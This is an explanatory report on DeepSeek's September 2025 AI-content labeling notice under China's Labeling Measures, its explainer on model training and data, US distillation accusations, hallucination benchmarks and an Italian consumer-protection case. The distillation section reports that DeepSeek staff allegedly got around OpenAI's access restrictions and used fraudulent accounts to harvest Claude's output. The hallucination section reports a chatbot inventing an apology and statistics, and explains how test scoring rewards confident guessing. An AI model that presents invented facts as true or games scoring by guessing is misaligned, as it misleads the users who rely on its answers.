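# DeepSeek's September 2025 Notice on Labeling AI-Generated Content and Its Explanation of How Its Models Are Trained

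## China's labeling rules and what DeepSeek's notice told users

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. It develops large language models, which write text by predicting one small piece (a token) at a time, and runs a chatbot that uses them. Liang Wenfeng, who also founded the hedge fund High-Flyer, started the company in 2023, according to Digiday's *A deep(er) dive into DeepSeek’s privacy policies*. The chatbot launched on 10 January 2025 and quickly rose to the top of Apple's US App Store, as Stoyanovich (2025) told a committee of the US House of Representatives in *Testimony of Dr. Julia Stoyanovich*. DeepSeek's R1 model, released the same month, sent the US stock market down sharply, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that training produces, under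 a permissive license, so anyone may download the models for free and run them.

DeepSeek published two documents on 1 September 2025. The first, the notice, announced how the company labels AI-generated content and what users may not do to the labels. The second, the explainer, describes how the models work, what data trains them and where they fail. DeepSeek publishes it in English on its own site under the title "Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek". Readers outside China learned of the notice mainly from the press, and the technology site Gizmochina gave one of the fuller accounts. Gizmochina paraphrases the notice, so its account can be used to compare the notice's duties with the law's, but not their exact wording.

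DeepSeek timed the notice for the day China's Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content (the Labeling Measures) came into force. Most of the notice makes sense only in the context of those rules.

### The Labeling Measures, article by article

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, released the Labeling Measures on 14 March 2025, according to the issuing notice in its *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It issued them jointly with the ministries for industry and for public security and the broadcasting regulator. Officials cited misinformation, fraud and impersonation as reasons for the rules, according to Yicai Global's *China’s New AI Content Labeling Rules Take Effect*. Videos with a cloned voice of Lei Jun, the founder of the phone maker Xiaomi, had drawn wide attention in China and more than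 120 million views, according to Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*.

The labeling measures have fourteen articles, available in an unofficial English translation in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). Article 2 applies them to online service providers already covered by China's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (media that algorithms generate or alter) and generative AI. The deep synthesis rules, set out in Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), cover services offered within mainland China, so the provider of a public chatbot there must comply with the labeling measures.

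Providers must apply two kinds of label. An explicit label is one users can plainly see or hear. Article 4 requires one for services covered by a particular clause of the deep synthesis rules. Inside Privacy's *China releases new labeling requirements for AI-generated content* describes the clause as covering content that could mislead or confuse the public, and gives chatbots as an example. For text, the provider can put the label at the beginning, middle or end, beside the text, or in the interface. If users can download, copy or export the output, the resulting file must also contain an explicit label.

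An implicit label is one that users do not readily notice. Article 5 requires providers to put it in a file's metadata, the descriptive information stored in the file's header. The label must give the nature of the content, the provider's name or code, and a reference number. Article 5 also encourages, but does not require, digital watermarks, which hide a signal in the content itself.

Article 6 sets separate rules for platforms where people post content. A platform must check each file's metadata for an implicit label. If it finds one, it tells readers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds none but the person posting declares the content to be AI-made, it tells readers that the content might be AI-generated. If there is neither an implicit label nor a declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of generation, it marks the content as suspected of being AI-generated.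 In all three cases, the platform adds its own name and reference number to the metadata. Article 7 requires app stores to ask developers whether an app offers generative AI and, if it does, to check its labeling materials.

Providers must also explain the methods and styles of their labels in the user agreement (Article 8). If a user asks, the provider may supply output without an explicit label, as long as the agreement makes the user responsible for labeling and the provider keeps the relevant logs for at least six months (Article 9). Text can therefore lawfully lack an explicit label, but there should be a record of it. Article 10 requires people who post AI-generated content to declare it, and forbids anyone to maliciously delete, alter, fabricate or conceal the labels, or to supply tools or services for doing so.

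The Measures contain no scale of fines. Article 13 leaves violations to the regulators, who act under other laws.

### What a label has to look like

The Measures leave the form of the labels to a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, which took effect on the same day. The full text is in the Standardization Administration of China's *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025). The standard specifies, for example, that an audio clip can carry a spoken label or the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

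The label for text is either a phrase or a small corner mark. The phrase must include "AI" or its Chinese equivalent and a word for "generated" or "synthesized", while a corner mark needs only "AI". The font and color must be legible. The rule for chat interfaces is slightly stricter. The provider must use the phrase rather than a corner mark and keep it on display, either near the content or somewhere suitable such as the top, bottom or background of the screen.

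The implicit label is a line of structured text in the metadata, in a field whose name includes "AIGC" (AI-generated content). Suppose that someone asks DeepSeek's chatbot for a table of train times and saves the answer as a file. The file and its numbers are invented, but a label in the standard's format would look like this:

```
{"AIGC":{"Label":"1",
"ContentProducer":"DeepSeek",
"ProduceID":"DS-20250901-0001",
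"ReservedCode1":"",
"ContentPropagator":"DeepSeek",
"PropagateID":"DS-20250901-0001",
"ReservedCode2":""}}
```

"Label" gives the status of the content, and 1 means AI-generated. "ContentProducer" holds the name or code of the service that made the content. Under the standard, these values use mainly single-byte characters and no spaces, so "DeepSeek" fits more easily than the company's full legal name. "ProduceID" is the provider's unique number for this piece of content. "ReservedCode1" is a spare field where the provider can store security information, such as a digital signature that helps reveal tampering. The last three fields record the same kinds of information for the platform that distributes the content. No platform has distributed this file yet, so under the standard DeepSeek copies the values of "ContentProducer" and "ProduceID" into "ContentPropagator" and "PropagateID".

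When the user posts the file on Weibo, a Chinese social network, Weibo reads the 1 in the metadata, tells readers that the table is AI-generated, and adds its own name and number in the propagator fields. The value 1 is one of three, which correspond to the three classes in Article 6. If the metadata had been lost, the value would be 2, for possibly AI-generated, if the user had declared the table to be AI-made. It would be 3, for suspected, if the user had declared nothing but Weibo had found the words "AI-generated" at the foot of the table.

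The format has no value that marks human work. A file without the string may come from a person, or it may have lost its label. The basic fields are plain text, so a forger could enter another company's name. The security field is meant to address this, but the standard makes it optional for providers.

### The notice beside the law

Here is the notice, as Gizmochina reports it, against the articles that cover the same ground.

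| DeepSeek's notice | Labeling Measures |
|---|---|
| Visible marks: text, audio or graphics | Articles 3 and 4 |
| Hidden marks with content type, company and unique number | Article 5 |
| No removing, changing, faking or hiding of labels | Article 10 |
| No tools or services for tampering | Article 10 |
| Possible legal consequences for violators | Article 13, through other laws |

Every row has a counterpart, and one detail suggests that DeepSeek followed the legal text closely. The notice lists audio announcements among the visible marks, though these were of little use for DeepSeek's chatbot. The English version of the terms of use (DeepSeek, 2026) describes the service's output as text, tables and code. The legal definition of an explicit label lists text, sound and images, and DeepSeek seems to have copied that list whole.

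As an announcement, DeepSeek's notice was ordinary, since other companies published similar ones. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Tencent's messaging service WeChat also published a post on 1 September, forbidding users to delete, tamper with, forge or conceal AI labels. Those are the four acts in Article 10. The law firm Linklaters' *China* lists DeepSeek with Tencent, Douyin, RedNote and Weibo among the companies that made public statements about their own measures and what users should do.

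DeepSeek chose where to put the visible labels. According to the explainer, they appear on the welcome page, at the end of generated text and at the bottom of the chat interface. Article 4 lets a provider label either the text or the interface, and DeepSeek does both. The labels also warn that the content may be inaccurate, which is a different message from the one the Measures require.

DeepSeek's ban on tampering may also be broader than the law's. Article 10 forbids *malicious* deletion and alteration. Gizmochina reports that users may not tamper with the labels at all, though a reporter could easily have dropped the qualifier. The terms of use are firmer evidence. Clause 5.3 of the 27 March 2026 version forbids users to "delete, alter, forge, conceal, or attempt to circumvent" the labels and does not mention malice. Someone who trims the words "AI-generated" from a private note has arguably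 broken the contract without breaking the law. Clause 3.1 also tells users to mark any output that they publish or disseminate as AI-generated. Article 10 puts a similar duty on people who post through online platforms, but the clause applies wherever they publish.

The terms are weaker on Article 8. The public notice could not fulfill that duty by itself because it is not a user agreement, and in clause 5.3 DeepSeek says only that it "has added labels within the platform". The clause does not describe the labels' style, and the clauses on AI-generated content do not mention metadata. Users have to follow the link to the explainer to find out where the labels appear. These are the English terms, which include provisions for users in many countries, and the Chinese terms may well be more detailed.

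That leaves the explainer itself, which no article of the Labeling Measures calls for. Whether some other rule did is a separate matter.

### Where the labels stop

Most people copy text from a chatbot rather than download files. Implicit labels are metadata in a file's header, so a paragraph pasted from DeepSeek into an email or a social media post has none. A visible label remains only if it is copied with the text and nobody deletes it. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, addressed this by including a disclaimer in text copied from its Qingyan chatbot. SenseTime reportedly put "AI-generated" tags on its digital humans and disclaimers in its chatbot's conversations. Both reports come from the AI-written digest attached to Caixin's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025), so they deserve some caution.

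A watermark could in principle survive the loss of metadata, because the signal is in the content itself. In text, the signal would have to be in something like the choice of words. But the standard doesn't require watermarks. Its diagram of implicit labels shows them in a dashed box, with a note that they are optional. A company can therefore comply fully by using only metadata, which is lost when someone takes a screenshot.

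The gap in labeling is wider for open weights, because the labels that the explainer describes belong to DeepSeek's own website and app. A person who downloads the weights and runs the model at home gets plain text, with no welcome page or line at the bottom of the screen. That person is also not a provider under the standard, which reserves the term for those who serve the public, including through programming interfaces. A company that builds a public chatbot in China on the same weights is a provider and has to add its own labels. The rules apply to the private user only when they post the text to a Chinese platform, where Article 10 requires them to declare that it is AI-generated. If they don't, the platform has to guess whether it is.

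### Enforcement in 2026

Regulators have since applied the rules to large and small companies. On 12 February 2026, the Cyberspace Administration published a batch of cases about unlabeled AI content on online platforms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms*. In April, it acted against ByteDance, the owner of Douyin, over the video editor Jianying (CapCut abroad), the virtual-character app Maoxiang and the AI creation site Jimeng, according to Jiang (2026), *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*. Reuters reported that authorities summoned the operators, ordered corrections, and warned and penalized those responsible, but gave no details of the penalties. The regulator cited the Cybersecurity Law and the generative AI rules alongside the labeling rules, according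 to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026). This follows Article 13 of the labeling rules, under which penalties come from other laws and regulations.

The same month, the regulator began a national campaign against misuse of AI, including poor labeling. According to its statement in iFeng's *中央网信办专项行动* (2026), it had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other AI products by 6 July. That total covers all types of violation, with no separate figure for labeling. The statement mentions DeepSeek as a cooperating company for screening its training data for malicious samples, not for its labels. A September update credited ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu with stepping up their chatbots' compliance on labeling, as reported in Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

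The clearest labeling case involved a much smaller firm, a Sichuan company whose WeChat mini-program offered AI chat and image generation. The program had no explicit labels, no implicit labels in the metadata and no labels on exported content, and the company had skipped a required safety assessment. Regulators ordered the program offline, according to the case list in Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026). App stores have begun to act on Article 7. Huawei added a review of AI labeling to its store, and in November Apple opened a page where developers can file generative AI declarations for apps in mainland China, as TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026) reports.

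## What the explainer says about how the models work and what trains them

DeepSeek wrote the explainer for ordinary users. It is short and has no formulas, no named datasets and hardly any figures. Its last part warns about hallucination, meaning false or made-up output presented as fact.

### Training, prediction and open weights

A DeepSeek model is a neural network, in effect a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. DeepSeek says its models have billions to trillions of them. Training adjusts the parameters by gradient descent, which DeepSeek mentions but does not explain.

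Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", and the model has read as far as "is". It gives every possible next token a probability. If "Paris" gets 10%, the usual measure of error is −ln(0.10), or about 2.30. The training software works out, for each parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower that error. It then moves the parameter slightly in the direction that helps:

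new value = old value − step size × slope of the error

Afterwards "Paris" might get 12%, which would lower the error to 2.12. The software repeats this over an enormous amount of text. DeepSeek divides training into two steps. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token from general text. In "optimization training", which most of the field calls post-training, the model trains further on question-answer pairs and safety data.

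Once the model is in service, its parameters stay fixed. It takes the user's message as input, calculates probabilities for the next token, adds one token to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. DeepSeek calls this inference. The model generates tables and code the same way.

DeepSeek releases its model weights and the code for running the models under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek calls this open source, but its list of what it releases does not include the training data. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the training or look up what went into it, though they can study and modify the finished model.

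### Does the model keep copies of its training data?

In its account of inference, DeepSeek states that the model "does not store copies of the original training data", which matters to anyone whose writing is on the web. It says the model predicts text token by token rather than retrieving or copy-pasting it.

The best argument for the claim is the size of the model compared with its training data. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens (word pieces), according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). That is about 22 tokens for each parameter. A parameter is a single number of limited precision and has no room for 22 tokens, so V3 cannot contain all of its training data. The model also does not look anything up in a library of documents when it answers.

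But a model that doesn't retain most of its training data can still retain some of it. Predicting one token at a time does not prevent copying, because the most likely next token may be the one that comes next in a real text. The probability that a model reproduces a passage exactly is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, the model reproduces the whole passage about once in 200 attempts. At 99% each, it does so about 60% of the time. Passages that appear many times in the training data, such as famous speeches and software licenses, are the most likely to have token probabilities this high.

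Cooper and colleagues (2025) used this kind of calculation in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested dozens of books and found that most models had not memorized most of them. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was an exception for a few titles, including the first Harry Potter novel, which it had memorized almost completely.

The dispute is partly about the word "copy". Llama contains no file of the novel, but it can reproduce the text when given the right opening words, and that may be what matters to an author. DeepSeek describes the mechanism correctly, but its flat denial is too strong for language models in general. The Llama result doesn't show how much V3 retains, and DeepSeek's explainer includes no test of this. Because V3's weights are open, outsiders with enough computing power can run one.

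### What goes into pre-training

DeepSeek names two categories of pre-training data in the explainer, and the *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models quotes both. The first is public data, meaning freely accessible information on the internet. The second is licensed data, which DeepSeek obtains from outside providers under signed agreements. The explainer does not name any website or provider, or give the share of each category.

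DeepSeek writes that pre-training does not need personal information and that it does not deliberately collect any to link with a particular person or account. It says it excludes sensitive information, credit card numbers and unique identifiers from its sources. It also concedes that web pages and licensed datasets may contain personal information by accident, given their size. It says it screens this out "as much as possible" and runs tests before using the data. The concession is realistic, because names, addresses and old forum posts are common on the public web and no filter catches them all.

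Other filters remove hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and possible infringement. For bias, DeepSeek combines algorithms with human reviewers, who look for statistical skews in the data and try to reduce their effect on the model. It does not describe how any of these filters work or how much they remove. The infringement filter is the hardest to understand, because software can recognize a credit card number by its format but can't tell from the text of a novel whether DeepSeek had permission to use it.

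### From a chat message to a training pair

DeepSeek's research team produces the question-answer pairs for optimization training, by hand or automatically. A small portion of the pairs may be based on what users type. The team also creates safety data to align the model with human values.

An invented user, Anna Weber in Cologne, asks the chatbot to write to her landlord at 8 Lindenstrasse that the heating has been off since Monday, and she signs with her full name. The model writes the letter. Under its privacy policy, updated on 10 February (DeepSeek, 2026), DeepSeek stores her personal data in China and keeps her input for as long as she has an account.

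What DeepSeek may do with the message next depends on a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". Under clause 4.3 of DeepSeek's terms of use, Weber can opt out by turning it off, which implies that the setting is on by default. The blogger cncsmonster reads the clause the same way in *Does DeepSeek Train on API Data?* and also quotes a right in the privacy policy to opt out of training.

If she leaves the setting on, DeepSeek may choose her message for training. In the explainer, it promises to encrypt, de-identify and anonymize the message first. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the stored text, but it doesn't limit what the model learns, because the training software needs readable text. De-identification and anonymization do limit this, since they should remove the name and the street and leave a request to tell a landlord that the heating has been off since Monday. A researcher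 or a program pairs the request with a good letter, and gradient descent makes that letter more likely, token by token, as a response to similar requests.

Weber's message is easy to anonymize. A longer one might identify its writer without a name, by mentioning a rare illness, a small employer and a court date. DeepSeek does not explain how it handles such cases. It also does not say, in either the explainer or clause 4.3, whether it withdraws a pair it has already made if the user later opts out.

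DeepSeek describes this use of data more narrowly in the explainer than in its legal documents:

| | Explainer | Terms of use, clause 4.3 | Privacy policy, table for European users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | User input | Inputs and outputs | User input, account, contact, device, log and location data, cookies |
| Amount | A small portion of the pairs | "To a minimal extent" | No limit in the table |
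| Purpose | Making question-answer pairs | Running and improving the service and its technology | Improving the service and training models |

The clause also covers the chatbot's answers, so the letter may become training material along with Weber's request. The privacy policy covers the most data, including location. Its entry combines training with ordinary work such as analyzing how people use the app, which leaves open whether anyone's location ends up in a training pair. A reader of the explainer would not expect location data to be used in training. The policy gives DeepSeek's "legitimate interests" as one legal basis for this processing, a ground that does not require the user's prior consent under European data protection law.

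These promises cover DeepSeek's own services. If Weber uses another company's app built on DeepSeek's platform, that company's privacy policy applies instead. If she runs the open weights on her own computer, the message never reaches DeepSeek.

### What the technical papers add

DeepSeek refers readers of the explainer to its technical reports, which are far more specific. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the size of the model and its training data, as well as the computing time of 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, equivalent to about 318 years on a single chip. It also describes a design called a mixture of experts, which saves computation by using only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters for each token.

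The best comparison for optimization training is R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3-Base, the pre-trained version of V3. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes four stages. DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. At this stage the rewards came from fixed rules, such as whether a mathematical answer was correct or a program ran. Next, the model wrote many candidate answers, and DeepSeek kept the best and mixed them with material on other tasks. This gave about 800,000 samples for fine-tuning, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of the field. Finally, a second round of reinforcement learning made the model more helpful and less harmful.

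The explainer covers little of this. DeepSeek does not mention reinforcement learning there, although it was central to R1's reasoning. DeepSeek also writes that its team makes question-answer pairs "manually or automatically". A model wrote many of the answers used to train R1, but someone who had read only the explainer might think researchers wrote them.

The papers also disclose more about sources than the explainer does. In the supplement to its *Nature* article on R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek states that it trained V3-Base only on web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data, meaning text written by AI models. The explainer does not mention e-books. Stanford CRFM could not tell whether DeepSeek had gathered them itself or taken them from existing public datasets. This gap is important for books because some public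 collections contain pirated copies.

In the same passage, which Stanford CRFM quotes, DeepSeek also admits that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have picked up knowledge from those models indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not intentionally add OpenAI's output during the "cooldown", the last phase of pre-training.

### The accusations of distillation

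On 8 September 2026, three US agencies published a joint advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of deliberately distilling American models. Distillation here means training one model on the output of another, usually stronger, model. The agencies say the companies have done this on a huge scale, against the American companies' terms, and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

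According to the agencies, DeepSeek has run an organized campaign since at least late 2024 to generate synthetic training data for models including V3 and R1. They say it targeted twelve American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. DeepSeek allegedly extracted skills including legal work, creative writing and acting as an agent. The agencies also call DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring the distilled data. That figure is about $2 for each GPU hour in the V3 report, which looks like the price of renting chips, so it would leave out the cost of data from any source.

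At least eight of the twelve models on the list of targets came out after R1's release in January 2025, so they cannot have helped to train the original R1 or V3. The agencies may mean the updated versions that DeepSeek released later that year, but they do not say so. They also date the distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out only in August and September 2025. In the passage on DeepSeek, they cite no logs, account records or matching outputs. None of this disproves the central charge, but it makes the details hard to rely on.

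American companies had made similar accusations in February. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' output. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

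DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000 exchanges, a small part of that total. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that so few would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, and suggests that a small team collected them, unknown to much of the company. Still, if DeepSeek had kept every exchange, they would have equaled almost a fifth of the 800,000 samples used to fine-tune R1. Many of them were probably unsuitable, though, because some requests had Claude grade answers and others asked for replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass censorship. Anthropic also could not count what DeepSeek may have taken from other companies' models.

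DeepSeek's statement in *Nature* neither answers nor contradicts these charges. It concerns the pre-training of V3-Base, whereas distilled answers would be most useful in the later stages. Stanford CRFM found that DeepSeek had not fully explained where it got the data for turning V3 into R1. The explainer never mentions the output of other companies' models. Such output might count as pairs made "automatically", or it might fall outside every category on the list.

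Beijing rejected the advisory the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress in AI to self-reliance, but had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). The commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It also defended distillation as common practice and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry was defending the method more than denying that DeepSeek used it. DeepSeek is at least consistent on this point, since clause 4.2 of its terms lets users train other models on its chatbot's output.

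DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Two days after the advisory, Stan knew of no public rebuttal by any of the six companies of the specific allegations (*China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026).

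## The warnings about hallucination and the Italian case that tested them

In the last part of the explainer, DeepSeek divides the risks of its models into limitations that come from immature technology and harm that comes from misuse.

The main limitation is hallucination, which DeepSeek traces to "the limitations of current model principles" and calls a challenge for the whole AI industry. The company says it is working to reduce hallucination but "cannot guarantee" that its models will be free of it.

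Chow's South China Morning Post article, *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training*, quotes the company as calling the problem "unavoidable". That is stronger than the wording of the English explainer, where the word does not appear, though it may come from the Chinese text. DeepSeek expressed the same view three weeks later, when it told Italy's competition and consumer protection authority, the AGCM, that hallucination was "ineliminabile" (impossible to eliminate) and that developers could only mitigate it, according to the authority's decision, AGCM (2025).

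DeepSeek also warns users not to treat output as professional advice on medical, legal or financial questions, and to consult experts instead. It adds that output "should not serve as the basis for further actions or inactions", which, taken literally, would exclude most uses of a chatbot. DeepSeek's terms of use contained this passage almost word for word before the explainer was published, as quoted in *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025), a resolution by Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM. The terms also made users solely responsible for what they did with the output. DeepSeek left that sentence out of the explainer, so the passage now reads as advice to users rather than as a limit on the company's liability.

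DeepSeek lists privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination under misuse. It writes that "the technology itself is neutral" and that risks arise from how people apply it. That fairly describes using a chatbot to write scam emails, but it does not fit bias, because any statistical skews that DeepSeek's reviewers miss in the training data can be in the model before anyone uses it. DeepSeek's safeguards include internal risk management, safety assessments and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, but it gives no results from any of them.

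### Why predicting text produces false statements

A model learns that Paris is the capital of France because that fact appears in a huge number of texts. A rare fact may appear in the training data once or never, so the model learns what form the answer should take without learning the answer. Suppose a user asks for the birthday of an obscure engineer. The model has learned that a date follows "was born on", but it has no other information, so it spreads its probability over 365 days. The date it writes will be wrong about 99.7% of the time, though the sentence will read as smoothly as a true one.

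The training objectives would lead language models to make errors even if the training data had none, as 陈 (2025) explains in slides on a paper by Adam Kalai and colleagues about why these models hallucinate. The slides open with a question about the title of Kalai's dissertation. GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama gave three different titles, all wrong, and DeepSeek's model placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005.

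Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and zero by admitting that it doesn't know, so developers who train for high scores on these tests get models that guess. If a wrong answer cost a point, the same guess would score 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average, and guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right.

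The guesses often come with convincing detail. *DeepSeek与AI幻觉* (沈 and 张, 2025), a set of slides from Tsinghua University, gives an example. Someone asked DeepSeek's chatbot how the finance industry used DeepSeek, and it replied that a leading bank had cut its bad-loan rate by 4.2 percentage points.

### What the remedies can do

One of the three remedies DeepSeek names in the explainer is better training data. A model tends to repeat false claims that appear often in its training data, so filtering out unreliable pages helps prevent these errors. It does little to prevent errors about obscure facts, such as the engineer's birthday.

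The explainer also mentions "optimizing alignment strategies" without saying what they are. DeepSeek gave the Italian authority more detail in its formal commitments, *PS12942* (2025). It trains its models on question-answer pairs aimed at reducing hallucination and uses a reward model, a second model that scores answers, to penalize invented ones. Reinforcement learning then makes such answers less likely. This method is limited by the reward model's ability to recognize false answers, since it can't penalize those it misses.

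The third remedy is retrieval-augmented generation. Software searches for relevant documents and adds them to the model's input, and the model uses them to write its answer. If one of the documents gives the engineer's date of birth, the probability of that date rises from 1 in 365 to near certainty. The model can read the date instead of recalling it, and current models are better at reading than at recall. 蒋, 鲁 and colleagues, in *警惕 AI“信口开河”*, tested 37 Chinese and American models at the University of Hong Kong and found them better at staying faithful to supplied material than at getting facts right.

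But retrieval helps only when the chatbot uses it. In December 2025, the AGCM found that DeepSeek's chatbot searched the web only if the user switched on the search function, and even then not for every question. Otherwise it answered from what the model had learned in training. A search can also return a page with wrong information.

### How often DeepSeek's models make things up

The explainer gives no hallucination rate. Outsiders have measured one, most regularly with Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 questions in six subject areas. An AI agent wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly. It declined to answer most of the rest.

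At the end of July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 84% for V4 Flash 0731, the newest figure for a DeepSeek model. The rate excludes questions the model answered correctly. Of the 6,000 questions on the test, it answered about 2,220 (37%) correctly, gave false answers to about 3,180, and declined about 600. It therefore gave false answers to about 53% of all the questions. The questions are hard, so neither percentage measures how often the chatbot errs in ordinary use.

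The previous V4 Flash had a rate of 95% and the same accuracy. The update made the model somewhat more likely to decline to answer, which prevented about 420 false answers, but it did not make the model more knowledgeable.

The blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro had a hallucination rate of 94% in June 2026, compared with 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2, another Chinese model with open weights. DeepSeek is right that the whole industry has the problem. But GLM-5.2 also works by predicting tokens, and its rate was less than a third of V4 Pro's, so token prediction cannot account for most of V4 Pro's rate.

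Artificial Analysis now runs version 1.1 of the test, so older rates may not be comparable with new ones. DeepSeek released a newer model, V4.1 Flash, in October 2026. Ferreira (2026), in *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever*, reports that the model still has problems with hallucination in agentic work, where a model carries out a task in many steps.

### The complaint in Italy

The AGCM began its case on 2 April 2025. It tried to send DeepSeek the opening notice, got no reply, and published the notice in its bulletin on 16 June instead, which is why most accounts date the case to June. DeepSeek had withdrawn its app from Italian app stores after 29 January, so the case was mainly about the website.

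The authority's objection was narrow. The only notice in the chat window read "AI-generated, for reference only", and it was in English even when the user wrote in Italian. The home, sign-up and log-in pages had no warning about hallucination. The terms of use said that output might contain errors, but they were also in English, and users had to scroll to the bottom of the homepage to find them.

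The AGCM relied on the Italian Consumer Code. It reasoned that choosing DeepSeek over a competitor is a commercial decision, and that users who do not know about hallucination make that decision falsely believing the answers are reliable. The same belief could affect what they do about an illness or an investment. The EU's AI Act would not have required DeepSeek to warn of hallucination, according to BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*. The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* cites Article 13 of the Act as imposing such a duty, but that article covers high-risk systems, not chatbots in general.

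### Why "AI-generated" was not enough

A label on AI-generated content shows where a text came from, and it is correct whether the text is true or false. The table of train times in the labeling standard's example would have the same metadata even if the times were wrong, because the format has no field for accuracy.

Labels mainly help people who come across a text later and might think a person wrote it. Someone typing into DeepSeek's chat window already knows that a machine is answering but may not know that it can invent a court ruling or a drug dose, and the phrase "for reference only" hardly explains this risk.

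In July 2025, Chinese media reported that DeepSeek had apologized to the actor Wang Yibo, but the company's chatbot had fabricated the apology, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation About Wang Yibo Highlights Risks of Model Hallucination* (2025). A label would have shown readers that AI wrote the text, but not that DeepSeek had never apologized.

### From the explainer to the commitments

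On 27 August 2025, DeepSeek asked to see the AGCM's file. It published the explainer five days later, while the case was pending, and proposed its first commitments in mid-September. There is no sign that DeepSeek wrote the explainer for Italy, since the publication date matches China's labeling rules and the AGCM's decision never mentions it. But the explainer touches on the same complaint, because the "prominent warning labels" it describes are also meant to tell users that the content may be inaccurate.

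DeepSeek gave the AGCM a seemingly different account that month. It argued that users had been well enough informed before the case began, citing the notice "Generated by AI, for reference only" below the input box and a similar line inside answers on sensitive topics. Neither includes a warning that the content may be inaccurate. DeepSeek may have changed the labels after the case began, used clearer ones in China, or paraphrased "for reference only" generously in the explainer.

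The AGCM closed the case with decision no. 31784 of 16 December 2025. It made DeepSeek's commitments binding and did not find an infringement. They go further than the explainer in several respects:

| | Explainer | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | Content is AI-generated and may be inaccurate | Content is AI-generated; always check answers, which may contain inaccuracies |
| Place | Welcome page, end of generated text, bottom of the chat interface | Sign-up page and permanently below the input box |
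| Medical, legal and financial topics | General advice to consult experts | Extra banner in the answer itself, telling users to check it |
| Language | Not stated | Italian for the banners and the full terms of use |
| Technical work | Better data, alignment, retrieval | Data filtering, special training pairs, a reward model, live search that favors authoritative sources |
| Target for the hallucination rate | None | None |

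The new banner includes an instruction to users, and the AGCM gave weight to the word "always" and to the open mention of inaccuracies. The banner also links to the translated terms, which DeepSeek shows by default to visitors with Italian IP addresses. According to the AGCM, this would be DeepSeek's first country-specific version of the site.

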